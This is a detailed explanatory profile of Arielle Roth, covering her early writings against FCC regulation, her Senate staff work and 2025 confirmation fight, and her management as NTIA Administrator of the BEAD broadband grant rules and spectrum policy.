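# Arielle Roth: career, confirmation and work as NTIA Administrator

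## Who is Arielle Roth, and what prepared Roth to lead NTIA?

Arielle Roth is a telecommunications lawyer who has led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, since 30 July 2025. Roth spent the previous ten years working on policy in Washington, first at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and then on staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and in Congress.

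NTIA, which dates from 1978, advises the president on communications policy, manages the radio frequencies that federal agencies use, and runs grant programs for broadband. Its head has two titles, both listed in the agency's official biography, *Arielle Roth*. The president appoints the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information with the Senate's consent, and whoever holds that post also runs NTIA as its Administrator.

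Congress set up the FCC as a separate, independent commission. It writes binding rules for phone, cable and internet companies and licenses the frequencies that everyone outside the federal government uses. NTIA has no such power over companies, but it can put the administration's view to the FCC and attach conditions to the money it gives out.

Both agencies manage spectrum, or radio frequencies. Strong signals on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so someone has to divide the frequencies among the military, other government agencies, phone companies, satellite operators and other users. NTIA manages the federal share and the FCC manages the rest, so moving a band from military radar to mobile phones requires action by both.

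NTIA's largest grant program is Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD). Congress gave it $42.45 billion in the 2021 infrastructure law, and NTIA distributes the money through the states to companies that build networks in places without good service. NTIA's 2022 rules required states to put fiber-optic projects first. A state could generally turn to fixed wireless or satellite only where no company offered fiber for less than a cost ceiling the state had set. NTIA dropped that preference in June 2025, shortly before Roth arrived.

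### Education and the Hudson Institute

Roth studied philosophy and law in Canada before working in telecommunications. Roth's questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of Toronto (2008, with high distinction) and a master's program in political theory that Roth left for law school. In 2013, Roth received degrees from McGill University in common law, which most Canadian provinces use, and civil law, the system based on a written code that Quebec uses. Roth also spent the fall of 2011 as a visiting student at Georgetown's law school and joined the Massachusetts bar in 2016.

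Roth's political leanings were clear early on. In the summer of 2010, Roth interned at the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Hudson Institute's *Arielle Roth*, a profile from Roth's time as a fellow, also mentions a job as communications assistant to Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister of Canada. Roth's Senate questionnaire omits that job, perhaps because it covers only employment after the first degree.

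Roth was a legal fellow at Hudson's Center for the Economics of the Internet from July 2015 to September 2017. Harold Furchtgott-Roth, an economist who is not related to her, founded and directs the center. He was chief economist of the House Commerce Committee, a principal staff member behind the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and an FCC commissioner from 1997 to 2001 (Furchtgott-Roth, 2017, *Comments of Harold Furchtgott-Roth and Washington Legal Foundation*). He later wrote a book on how the FCC had failed to carry out the act's reforms. *The Unvanquished* (Furchtgott-Roth, 2017), a draft paper on the FCC, begins with the sentence "Federal agencies regulate the economy at will."

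In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at the Hudson Institute*, Roth (2025) called Furchtgott-Roth "my mentor" and credited the center for a conviction that ineffective subsidies distort markets and crowd out innovation. The questionnaire lists seventeen pieces from 2015–17. Roth wrote ten of them with Furchtgott-Roth and the last four, all from 2017, alone. The two also worked together after the fellowship. Hudson Institute's *A Conversation on US Communications Law* (2026) announced a July event for a new book on the subject by Furchtgott-Roth, Kirk Arner and Roth.

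Going by their titles, nearly all of the seventeen pieces attack the FCC for regulating more than Congress had told it to, and none is about broadband subsidies or the division of spectrum, the two largest parts of the NTIA job.

### The quarrel with the FCC

Most of that quarrel stems from how broadband is classified. US law treats a "telecommunications service", such as a phone line, as a common carrier, which Title II of the Communications Act requires to serve everyone on reasonable terms, supervised by the FCC. An "information service" is exempt from nearly all of this. The FCC first classified broadband as an information service in 2002, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telecommunications Act at 30 Hearing Memo* (2026). In February 2015, under the Democratic chairman Tom Wheeler, it moved broadband into Title II. The same decision, the Open Internet Order, set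 net neutrality rules that barred providers from blocking lawful traffic, slowing it down, or taking payment to favor some of it.

In March 2016 Wheeler proposed that broadband companies get a customer's express consent before almost any use of that customer's data. Roth objected on economic grounds in *Why The FCC's Proposed Privacy Rules Would Hurt Consumers*, a column written with Furchtgott-Roth. They argued that people differ in how much they mind being tracked, and that many would accept it for a lower price, which a company can offer if it earns money from browsing data. If the law prevented this for everyone, those customers would pay more or get slower service for protection they didn't want. Customers who do care could already buy a virtual private network or use encryption. The column's only empirical evidence is a claim that Europe, with stricter privacy rules, has weaker investment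 and higher prices. This is weak evidence, because the column gives no figures and European telecom regulation differs from the American kind in many other ways.

Two weeks later, Furchtgott-Roth and Roth raised the stronger objection in *How the FCC's Proposed Privacy Rules Would Create a False Sense*. The rules would bind broadband companies but not Facebook and Google, over which the FCC had no authority. Customers might think their data was safe even though the companies that used it most had not changed their practices. Furchtgott-Roth and Roth preferred the older Federal Trade Commission (FTC) standard, which let a company use customer data as long as its practices were not "unfair or deceptive".

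Supporters of the rules thought broadband companies were a special case. Free Press' *Breaking Down the FCC's Proposal to Protect Broadband Privacy* described them as the gateways to everything online and said they had a commercial motive to exploit what passes through. In response to the argument about encryption, the Consumer Federation of America said that most websites did not use it at the time, and that a provider could learn a household's browsing habits and daily routine even when they did. It added that the FTC had no jurisdiction over common carriers and no power to write privacy rules.

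Roth and Furchtgott-Roth agreed with their opponents that the 2015 order had taken broadband out of the FTC's jurisdiction, but they wanted to undo the order, while their opponents wanted the FCC to fill the gap. The FCC adopted consent rules in the fall of 2016, and Congress repealed them the next spring. McSweeny (2017), then an FTC commissioner, counted the repeal among changes "deeply unpopular with the American public".

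### Cities, states and section 706

The August 2016 piece concerns a different FCC decision. Tennessee and North Carolina had laws that kept city-owned broadband networks from expanding beyond their existing territory or made it harder. Some cities wanted to reach poorly served areas nearby, and in February 2015 the FCC overrode the state laws. According to Justia's *State of Tenn. v. Fed. Commc'n Comm'n* (2016), the agency relied on its mandates to remove barriers to broadband and promote competition. The Sixth Circuit federal appeals court reversed the FCC's decision on 10 August 2016.

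In *Sixth Circuit Protects Federalism from an Overreaching Federal Communications Commission*, Roth and Furchtgott-Roth (2016) welcomed the ruling. They argued that a state's authority over its own cities is a cornerstone of state sovereignty, so a federal agency needs explicit authorization from Congress to come between them. The FCC had only section 706 of the 1996 act, which tells it to promote broadband through price caps, pro-competitive measures or "other regulating methods that remove barriers to infrastructure investment" but does not mention overriding state law. They also had an economic reason: they thought the states were trying to keep government-owned providers from competing unfairly and tending toward monopoly.

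The defense is that a state law forbidding a city to build a network is, on an ordinary reading, a barrier to infrastructure investment, and that one more provider means more competition. This doesn't answer the point about plain words, and the commissioners who had backed the order did little to answer it after they lost. Rash (2016), in *Court Says FCC Broadband Rule Violated State Regulatory Rights*, found them repeating that wide access to broadband is a good thing, although the court had ruled on the agency's authority.

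The co-authors stretched the ruling somewhat by presenting it as a check on section 706 in general, when the court had decided only the matter of states and their cities. In *FCC Loses Key Muni Broadband Case*, TechFreedom, which also opposed the FCC, regretted that the ruling was so narrow and noted that two other appeals courts had accepted the broad reading of section 706. The commentary was also not disinterested. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise law firm and policy center, had filed a brief in the case on behalf of Furchtgott-Roth, according to the foundation's *Tennessee v. FCC; North Carolina v. FCC* and the article itself.

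Roth has since deferred less to states. In the 2025 Hudson speech, Roth said that any state taking BEAD money must exempt BEAD providers from state net neutrality rules. The two positions are compatible because a state can refuse a grant but could not refuse the FCC's order.

Six months later, Roth challenged the broad reading itself. *A Communications Reform Priority* (Roth, 2017), a working paper for the same foundation, called for Congress to cut back the FCC's powers under section 706. Roth worried about how the FCC might use the broad reading after the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Open Internet Order in June 2016. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Federal Regulatory Reading List* (2017) lists three areas where it might apply: neutrality duties for companies other than broadband providers, the privacy policies of "edge providers" (firms such as Google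 that supply content and applications), and broadband itself, even if the Open Internet Order fell. Roth also thought that extending the privacy rules to edge providers to make them even would do more harm than leaving them uneven.

The fear has some logic, because the FCC argued that open networks encourage new online services, which attract customers, whose money pays for network expansion. Reasoning that indirect could justify rules for much of the internet. Still, Roth and Furchtgott-Roth had written in March 2016 that the FCC had no authority over Facebook and Google, and the court decision that followed was about broadband providers.

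Defenders could also cite the D.C. Circuit's 2014 ruling in *Verizon v. FCC*, which accepted section 706 as a separate source of power but limited it to rules that concerned communications by wire or radio and served the spread of broadband. Judge Laurence Silberman, whom the 2016 article quotes, thought the FCC had "carte blanche" even with such limits. The prediction about edge providers went untested because the FCC, by then under a Republican majority, voluntarily gave up the broad reading in December 2017.

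### Net neutrality

On 1 May 2017 the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the challenge to the Open Internet Order. Judges Sri Srinivasan and David Tatel wrote in a concurring opinion that rehearing the case made especially little sense when the FCC was about to propose replacing the rules.

Roth drew the opposite conclusion in a 12 May essay for the Washington Legal Foundation, *Corrosive Legal Uncertainty Remains after DC Circuit's Rehearing Denial*. If one commission could make broadband a common carrier and the next could reverse that decision, a third could restore the rules, and companies would face "volatile seesawing" with every change of party. Roth saw this as the reason to rehear the case, arguing that only Congress could settle the matter permanently and that Republicans there would have little leverage for a compromise without pressure from the courts.

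The legal case came from the two dissents. Judge Janice Rogers Brown argued that whether to run internet access as a public utility is too large a question for an agency to decide without explicit permission from Congress. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, not yet on the Supreme Court, relied on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court had held that cable companies exercise editorial judgment when they choose channels, and Kavanaugh reasoned that broadband companies have the same right over what they carry, even if they have seldom used it. Furchtgott-Roth made the First Amendment argument in the July 2017 comments to the FCC, claiming that a provider offering a service without terrorist training videos would break the rules.

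Srinivasan and Tatel answered each objection. They said the Supreme Court had left the classification of broadband to the FCC in 2005. They also said the rules covered only companies that sell access to the whole internet, so a company that openly offered customers an edited version would be exempt. If that is right, Furchtgott-Roth's example fails, and so does much of the free-speech objection. Outside the court, New America's *Net Neutrality Wins Again in Federal Court* (2017) defended the rules as a response to "over a decade of industry shenanigans", whereas Roth described censorship by providers as hypothetical.

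Roth was right about the seesaw over net neutrality rules. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 and restored them under a Democratic majority in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025. No judge on that court asked for a vote on rehearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Denies Rehearing in Net Neutrality Challenge* (2025). The rules' supporters let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass that August. One reason was fear of a precedent that would constrain a future FCC, according to Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025). The Sixth Circuit had relied on the wording of the statute without addressing the First Amendment.

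### On staff at the FCC and in Congress

Roth joined the Federal Communications Commission in September 2017 as legal adviser in its Wireline Competition Bureau. The bureau handles phone and wired broadband policy, including the fund that subsidizes service in rural areas and for poor households. It was also in charge of the net neutrality repeal, which the commission approved three months after Roth arrived. The Senate questionnaire doesn't describe Roth's part in that work, if any.

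A year later Roth became wireline adviser to Michael O'Rielly, a Republican commissioner. Such advisers study the items due for a vote and recommend a position. O'Rielly was an easy fit for someone from Hudson. The Hudson Institute (2018) had hosted him with Furchtgott-Roth that February and praised him as "a consistent voice of conservative principles". Roth stayed until January 2021. In those years the FCC set up the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, a large broadband subsidy awarded by auction. Roth's 2025 speech cited the fund's stalled and collapsed projects as a warning for BEAD. This wireline work was probably Roth's most useful preparation for the grants side of NTIA.

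Roth had much less experience with spectrum. From January to April 2021, Roth was an attorney in the FCC's Wireless Telecommunications Bureau, which deals with mobile services and spectrum licenses. The FCC then lent Roth to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles communications bills, until August. Roth next spent a year and a half as legislative counsel to Senator Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican.

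On the questionnaire, Roth marked all of these jobs as non-managerial. The first job Roth marked as managerial was the next one, as Ted Cruz's policy director for telecommunications on the Senate Commerce Committee, which began in January 2023.

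## What did Roth do on Ted Cruz's committee staff, and how was the nomination decided?

Roth started working for Cruz on the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2023. The committee writes communications bills, oversees the FCC and NTIA, and questions nominees to lead both agencies. Cruz was its senior Republican at the time and became chairman two years later, when Republicans took control of the Senate.

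A policy director runs one party's work on one subject. The work involves drafting bills, negotiating over them with other senators' offices, preparing members for hearings, and writing the letters and reports senators use to press agencies for answers. In the Senate Commerce Committee questionnaire, Roth described the job as managing staff and balancing the interests of senators and outside parties with business before the committee.

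The bills, letters and reports carry Cruz's name rather than his staff's, so they are better evidence of what Roth worked on than of what Roth thought. Cruz told the Senate in July 2025 that Roth had "led my legislative and oversight efforts on communications and broadband policy" (Congressional Record, 2025). He also credited Roth with "policy victories many said were impossible", though he didn't name any.

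### Cruz's agenda on broadband and spectrum

Cruz frequently targeted BEAD in his oversight. He published a report on waste in federal broadband funding in September 2023. In November 2024, after the election, he warned Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, that the next Congress would review the program.

Cruz opened Roth's confirmation hearing by saying that BEAD had not connected a single American because the Biden administration had put "partisan requirements" on climate resilience and prices ahead of building networks. He said Congress had never approved those requirements. The Senate Commerce Committee published his statement as *Sen. Cruz: Arielle Roth "Ideally Suited" to Lead NTIA*.

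The complaint about prices has a basis in the statute. The 2021 law requires every company that takes BEAD money to offer a low-cost plan, but it explicitly gives NTIA no authority to regulate rates. NTIA pressed states to specify a price for that plan before it would approve their proposals. Cruz considered this a form of rate regulation, though one can also read it as the only way to give the low-cost requirement any effect.

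Cruz was right that nobody yet had service through BEAD. Two weeks after the hearing, he put the wait at 1,241 days, counting from when the infrastructure law took effect, and blamed a 14-step approval process, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: Arielle Roth Will Pursue a Win-Win Solution on Spectrum*. But removing a climate rule would not necessarily shorten that process. Congress also caused some of the delay by sending the money through the states and making NTIA wait for new FCC coverage maps before dividing it up.

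Cruz wanted to move more spectrum from federal agencies to phone companies. The FCC's power to auction licenses had lapsed in March 2023, two months after Roth joined the committee, and Congress did not restore it until July 2025. Cruz's main spectrum bill, the Spectrum Pipeline Act of 2024, would have required NTIA to find mid-band frequencies that the government could use more efficiently, so that the FCC could reallocate them for commercial use. Phone companies value the mid-band because its signals travel fairly far and carry a lot of data. The military uses much of it for the same reasons, and several senators later questioned Roth about that conflict.

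### What Roth said about BEAD in 2024

Roth criticized BEAD in person at least once in these years, on a panel in Washington on 11 June 2024 about BEAD and the FCC's new Democratic majority. The Federalist Society, which held the event, wrote in its advertisement that some people thought NTIA's requirements amounted to "rate-regulation of the internet".

Roth said NTIA was "preoccupied with attaching all kinds of extra legal requirements on BEAD" and with "a woke social agenda", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Confirms Roth to Lead NTIA* (2025). She said these burdens "deter participation in the program and drive up costs".

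Roth's remark makes a legal objection and an economic one. The legal objection is that NTIA had gone beyond the statute, the same objection Roth had made to the FCC at the Hudson Institute. The economic objection is that if every condition costs a builder money, fewer companies will bid, and those that do will ask for larger subsidies. This is plausible, but its importance depends on the size of those costs, and Roth gives no figure in the quoted remark.

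Fifteen Democratic senators defended BEAD a year later, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rewrote the program's rules. In a letter to him on 25 June 2025 (Office of Sen. Cortez Masto, *Letter to Lutnick on BEAD Notice*, 2025), they argued that Congress had meant the states to decide how to reach every unserved home, because a technology that works in one state's terrain and climate may fail in another's. They also said the program was about to produce results. Three states had full approval, and 42 others had at least started taking bids or choosing builders.

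The senators did not defend the labor and climate conditions that critics of BEAD disliked most. They instead turned the legal objection against the Trump administration, arguing that it was adding a rule Congress never wrote by giving priority to the "cheapest" technology. They also called the FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, which Roth has also cited as a warning, "deeply-flawed" and said Congress had designed BEAD to avoid its mistakes.

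### The nomination

Roth was first a contender for the FCC seat that Jessica Rosenworcel, the former Democratic chairwoman, had left. President Trump needed a Republican for the seat and chose Olivia Trusty over Roth, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Confirms Roth as NTIA Head*. He picked Roth for NTIA soon afterwards and sent her nomination to the Senate on 3 February 2025.

On the committee's questionnaire, nominees name the top three challenges facing the agency. Roth's first was "finishing the job" of connecting all Americans to broadband, with the money spent effectively and "consistent with the law as written by Congress". Her second was making more use of the country's spectrum while protecting national security.

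The third was to restore American leadership in the international bodies that set telecommunications standards. Roth named the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and its World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments meet every few years to revise the treaty on who may use which frequencies. NTIA helps prepare the American position. She wanted US interests to drive the decisions, "not those of our adversaries".

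AI is not on the list, although NTIA had published reports on AI policy in 2024. It hardly came up at the hearing either. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised it, and Roth replied that American leadership in AI was very important and that expanding access to spectrum would help meet the demand AI creates. Cruz's proposal to tie BEAD money to a pause on state AI laws came in June, after the committee had voted on Roth.

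### The hearing of 27 March 2025

Most of the senators' questions were about BEAD. Lutnick had announced a "rigorous review" of the program earlier that month, and Democrats wanted to know how it would affect work the states had already finished. The law firm Akin Gump summarizes the exchanges in *Roth Confirmation Hearing Shines Spotlight on Broadband Access and Spectrum Issues* (2025).

Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked about Delaware, Louisiana and Nevada, the three states whose final plans NTIA had already approved. Roth said the goal was to get broadband "to every single state as expeditiously as possible". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Roth to promise that each state would keep its full allocation. Roth promised to follow the law but said a nominee could not commit to a specific outcome. Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked whether states would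 have to pause and how long the review would take, and Roth gave no timeline.

A promise to follow the law did not settle much, because each party thought its own version of BEAD was the one Congress had enacted. Nominees often avoid commitments about decisions they haven't studied, and Lutnick, who would be Roth's superior, was running the review. Still, the questions about approved plans were fair. In June, before Roth took office, Lutnick's overhaul withdrew the three approvals and made the states reopen bidding.

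Roth was more forthcoming with Cruz, who said the Biden administration had put a "thumb on the scale" for fiber although the statute is neutral. He asked her to commit to running BEAD without favoring any technology, individual or company, and she did. "Individual" referred to Elon Musk, who was then a close adviser to Trump and whose company SpaceX owns the satellite internet service Starlink. Looser rules on technology could bring Starlink much more BEAD money. Reuters' *US Senate panel advances Trump nominee to oversee $42-billion government internet fund* (2025) reported that Roth denied the program would be run for Musk's benefit.

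Markey questioned whether satellite service was as cheap as its supporters thought, arguing that it costs little to start but a lot to maintain over many years compared with fiber. Cruz disputed this and said that the Biden administration had kept Starlink out of BEAD for partisan reasons. Roth did not take a side on the costs. She spoke to Cantwell of an "all of the above solution", and to Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted satellites included, of seeing which technology suits which rural area. Whether satellite is cheaper depends on how many years of costs one counts, and a commitment to neutrality does not settle that.

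Cruz asked Roth to commit to expanding commercial access to spectrum while protecting national security. Roth agreed and said that national security "needs to be paramount" in any such discussion. Cruz also raised Trump's plan for an "Iron Dome" missile defense system, which would need its own frequencies, and Roth offered to work with all parties on a solution.

Cantwell pressed harder about two sets of frequencies that phone companies wanted and the Defense Department was studying: the lower 3 gigahertz band (3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz) and the 7 and 8 gigahertz bands. Roth committed to reviewing the studies and said that any allocation should take national security into account, but she did not promise to wait until the studies were complete.

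Roth also promised to keep NTIA working closely with the FCC, to prevent federal broadband programs from paying for the same thing twice, and to develop unified American positions for the 2027 radio conference. When Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service, Roth pointed out that the FCC runs it. Blunt Rochester asked for support for the Digital Equity Act, a 2021 law that funds training in digital skills, and Roth again promised to abide by the law.

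### The arguments for and against Roth

Cruz cited Roth's experience and character in arguing for her confirmation. He said she knew telecommunications law "as well as anyone else in this town", worked tirelessly, and had support from dozens of outside groups. He overstated her time as Commissioner O'Rielly's wireline adviser, telling the committee that she had held the job for four years when she had held it for a little over two.

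He told Democrats that even if they objected to the administration's whole direction, they would do better with someone in the executive branch whom they knew and could call. He thought Roth was as receptive to their concerns as any nominee they were likely to see.

Cantwell answered that she had heard no commitment, "explicitly or even theoretically", to investments that Congress had already made. She acknowledged that her insistence on promises might frustrate colleagues, but said Democrats were asking the same of nominees throughout the government because they could see what the administration was cutting. She was also concerned about Musk and conflicts of interest. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Votes No on Trump Pick for NTIA* has her full remarks.

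Cantwell's second objection was about the military bands. She argued that the first Trump administration had rushed frequencies to market without enough study or coordination between agencies. Her examples included 5G phone signals that interfered with aircraft altimeters and with the detection of water droplets for weather forecasts. She agreed that the market needed more spectrum but wanted independent studies completed first, and said Roth had not been clear about waiting for them.

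Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the Republican who chairs the communications subcommittee, had also been withholding her support over the military's frequencies. She decided to back Roth after reading her written answers to follow-up questions, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Commerce Advances NTIA Nominee Roth on Mostly Party-Line, 16-12 Vote*. Roth had told her that the Defense Department "should have a seat at the table" in any study affecting its spectrum, while adding that NTIA "oversees and leads" the government's use of it. Fischer took this as a sign that Roth would make balanced decisions, though Roth had promised only to consult the military, not to give it a veto. Cantwell also had the written answers, but they did not change her mind.

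### The votes

The committee approved the nomination on 9 April by 16 votes to 12. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who voted by proxy, was the only Democrat to support Roth. Axios first reported the vote as 15–13 because Cantwell had listed Fetterman as a no. She later asked the committee to correct the record. Fetterman's office called the first version a "mix-up" and did not explain why he supported Roth.

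The full Senate took more than three months to act. It can confirm a nominee quickly if no senator objects, but Jacky Rosen of Nevada objected. Rosen had helped write the broadband part of the 2021 law, and her state had held final approval for its $416 million of BEAD money since January. When Lutnick's overhaul took that approval away, she said she would block fast confirmation of any Commerce Department nominee who dealt with broadband "until Nevada gets its BEAD funding" (Office of Sen. Rosen, *Rosen Condemns Trump Administration For Rescinding Approval of High-Speed Internet Funding*). She gave the Senate formal notice on 9 June.

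Rosen objected to Lutnick more than to Roth, who was not yet helping to run NTIA. Fifteen senators, including Rosen, wrote to Lutnick that month, making the same threat but setting a broader condition. They wanted every state to receive its whole allocation, including non-deployment funds, the money left after a state has paid for building networks.

One senator's objection can slow a nomination but cannot stop it. It forces the majority to spend floor time on cloture, a vote to limit further debate that needs only a simple majority for a nominee. The Senate voted for cloture on Roth by 50 to 34 on 17 July. The Congressional Record lists Rosen among the sixteen absent senators. The motion would have passed even with everyone present, since Republicans held 53 seats.

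The Senate confirmed Roth on 23 July 2025 by 52 votes to 41. Communications Daily and several other outlets reported the 52–42 tally first announced, which the Senate clerk then corrected, according to an editor's note in Axios. The roll call in the Congressional Record lists 41 senators against and seven who did not vote. Every Republican present voted for Roth, and Fetterman was again the only Democrat to join them.

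AT&T, T-Mobile, Comcast and others across the industry congratulated Roth. So did the Fiber Broadband Association and WISPA, which represents wireless internet providers, although their members compete for BEAD money. Such groups have to work with whoever runs NTIA, so their praise is weak evidence of what they expected from her. Brendan Carr, the FCC's Republican chairman, had a more specific reason to be pleased, because the FCC had just regained its power to auction spectrum and he wanted NTIA's help finding frequencies to sell.

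Roth took the oath of office on 30 July, as states were preparing to send NTIA their final BEAD plans under Lutnick's new rules.

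## What has Roth done with broadband grants and spectrum at NTIA?

Roth inherited rules that NTIA had issued on 6 June 2025, almost eight weeks before she took office. The *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) dropped the fiber preference and most of the labor, climate and pricing conditions that Republicans had attacked. It also required every state to hold at least one more round of bidding, the "Benefit of the Bargain" round, and to submit a final plan within 90 days.

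A project using any technology could now qualify as a "priority" project if its network offered download speeds of at least 100 megabits per second, upload speeds of at least 20 and a delay of no more than 100 milliseconds, and could "easily scale speeds over time". The speeds are simple to check, but states had to judge project by project whether a network could scale, and NTIA kept the right to overrule them.

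Among projects that qualified, a state had to choose the combination of bids that needed the least BEAD money. It could weigh other factors, such as network speed or completion date, only for bids within 15 percent of the cheapest. If a wireless company asked for $4,000 per location, a fiber company asking for $4,600 could still win, but one asking for $4,700 could not.

NTIA used Nevada as its example of waste. The state had set its cost ceiling at $200,000 per location and had chosen 24 project areas costing $100,000 or more per location. But NTIA did not say how many homes those areas contained, so the example does not show how much of Nevada's money would have gone to them.

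### How a state's plan becomes money

A company bids to serve a group of homes and businesses, stating how much BEAD money it needs and how much it will contribute. The state scores the bids, picks winners and sends NTIA a final proposal, which needs the Assistant Secretary's approval. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency, then issues the award. After signing the award, the state can draw on the construction money and make contracts with the winning companies.

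Iowa signed on 23 December 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Award* (2025) puts the state's allocation at $415.3 million but lets it draw only $200.5 million. Iowa cannot draw another $211 million, probably its non-deployment funds, until it meets a further condition.

Roth's NTIA intervened mainly when reviewing the proposals. It questioned states about individual projects and enforced the rules on companies' own contributions. It also overruled states by rejecting some projects they had chosen under the new rules, because it thought them too expensive or unlikely to work. The fifteen senators who wrote to Lutnick in June had wanted states to make such choices.

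### The argument of the Hudson speech

Roth explained her approach at the Hudson Institute on 28 October 2025, arguing that when the government pays too much for one technology, companies invest less in the alternatives and research slows. She said the biggest gains in rural broadband had come from innovation, not subsidies. Fixed wireless on unlicensed frequencies can now reach homes without a direct line of sight to a tower, and satellite companies that once offered 100 megabits per second have demonstrated ten times that.

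BEAD had not yet paid for any of this, which supports Roth's point about innovation. But BEAD had not paid for any fiber either, so the examples cannot show that heavy spending on fiber would have held the other technologies back. Her argument is strongest for the most expensive locations, where a cheaper technology may soon be good enough. It is weaker where fiber costs only slightly more to build, because Senator Markey's question about satellite's long-term maintenance costs matters more there.

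Her main worry was default, when a company wins an area and then fails to build or run the network. The community loses years as well as the money, because no other company can get a grant for the same homes in the meantime. BEAD's scoring may increase this risk, since a company that underestimates its costs is more likely to submit the lowest bid. To guard against default, Roth sought to check whether projects were feasible and make companies risk more of their own money. She also thought state regulation could push companies into default, so she placed new conditions on the states.

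### State price and net neutrality laws

A state that takes BEAD money must agree not to enforce net neutrality rules or price regulation against any company with a BEAD grant. The exemption covers all of the company's customers in the state, including those in cities that get no BEAD funding. Roth reasoned that price caps in cities would lead a company to move money there from its rural project.

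States must copy the wording into every contract. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a memo to the winning companies, shows that the wording goes further than the speech did. It protects a company's affiliates and counts a ban on data caps as a net neutrality rule. Roth had said the exemption would last for the grant's "period of performance", normally four years, but the contract extends it through the later years in which the federal government keeps a legal interest in the network. Satellite companies have a longer grant period, so Iowa's award runs to the end of 2040.

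Roth said the exemption was consistent with the 2021 law, which "explicitly prohibits regulating the rates charged for broadband service". But that clause, on which Cruz based his complaint about low-cost plans, limits only NTIA and does not mention state legislatures.

Stephanie Weiner, a former NTIA chief counsel who helped write the FCC's 2015 net neutrality order, made the legal case against Roth in Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*. The site belongs to an advocacy group that favors state affordability laws. Weiner pointed to two federal appeals courts that had let states regulate broadband where no federal law overrides them. She accepted that NTIA has wide discretion over grant terms but said each term needs some basis in law. She could find no legal basis for withholding funds over state affordability laws, particularly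 where those laws cover customers outside BEAD areas.

The best reply is that a state can keep its laws by turning down the money. But Weiner doubted that states were in a position to fight the condition in court, given the sums involved and the delays they had already faced. The rate clause also does not give the explicit authorization from Congress that Roth had demanded of the FCC in 2016.

New York is the only state with a broadband price law. It requires large providers to offer low-income households a plan for $20 a month, and the state said that its main providers already had plans largely in line with it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2025). If so, the law costs them little and diverts little money from rural projects. A stricter law could have a larger effect. Small cable companies were worried enough about such laws to ask NTIA for the exemption.

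NTIA had taken a similar position before Roth arrived. It told a California legislator that the state could lose its BEAD allocation of more than $1.8 billion if it passed a bill like New York's, and the legislator dropped the bill in July 2025. New York has been more resistant. In May 2026 its broadband office, which had not yet signed contracts with its winning companies, said that all providers must obey state law, including the price law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026). In a memo from the same period, NTIA urged companies to report any state that changes the required wording and warned that the state's award would be at risk.

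### Permits and future subsidies

States must also set up procedures for deciding on broadband permits within 90 days, give companies a single contact person, and keep fees close to what the permits cost to process. Roth blamed some of the failures in the FCC's earlier rural program on slow permits and long waits for access to utility poles. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute, a nonprofit that works on broadband policy, noted that NTIA had provided no money for the extra work. He also doubted that states could do much about local and federal permits, which they do not control.

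NTIA has more control over environmental reviews. It raised the number of project types that can skip a full review (called categorical exclusions) from 11 to 47, and it expects up to 95 percent of BEAD projects to qualify for faster treatment.

The last condition requires companies to certify that they will not need or take any other federal subsidy to build or run their BEAD networks. Roth thought that a company counting on a future bailout was more likely to default, and that its bid was unfair to competitors that were not counting on one.

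NTCA, which represents small rural providers, asked what this meant for members who already receive FCC support to run networks in the same areas. Its chief executive, Shirley Bloomfield, pointed out that the FCC had considered in 2023 whether BEAD networks would need continuing support. Some places may be too thinly populated for customers' bills ever to cover the running costs, and the certification could exclude a bidder that admits this and leave the area to one with more optimistic forecasts.

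Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, objected that NTIA announced the condition after companies had bid. He said he would have been "laughed out of the room" for proposing such a thing in an FCC auction. He also found the condition hard to reconcile with Republican complaints that the Biden administration had added requirements Congress never wrote. Roth could defend her conditions on policy grounds by arguing that they protect the networks while the Biden-era ones served other goals, but that would not give them a basis in the statute.

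### Results so far

Roth told a House subcommittee on 30 June 2026 that BEAD would serve nearly 4 million homes and businesses at an average cost to the program of $4,765 each (Roth, 2026, *Written Statement of Arielle Roth*), which comes to about $19 billion. About 62 percent of the locations would get fiber, 24 percent satellite, 13 percent fixed wireless and 2 percent cable.

Roth put the savings at more than $21 billion, up from at least $18 billion in the Hudson speech. This appears to be the gap between what Congress provided and what the states plan to spend on networks, rather than a comparison with what the same networks would have cost under the old rules. Some of the gap comes from buying satellite service instead of fiber, and some must come from having fewer locations to serve, because the June notice required states to remove places that already had adequate service. The money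 has not gone back to the Treasury, and most of it makes up the non-deployment funds.

The companies' own contributions are better evidence for Roth. They promised nearly $12 billion, about 40 percent of total costs, when the law requires only 25 percent. Having that much of their own money at stake gives them a strong reason to finish the projects.

Approvals took longer than NTIA had planned. It had promised to review each proposal within 90 days, so a state that met the September 2025 deadline should have had an answer by early December. NTIA approved plans from six more states and territories in February 2026. By the June hearing it had approved 54 of the 56 plans, and 52 states and territories had signed their awards. On 25 August, Roth announced that NTIA had approved all 56 plans (Hearn, 2026, *NTIA Roth’s Celebrates Major Policy Victory*).

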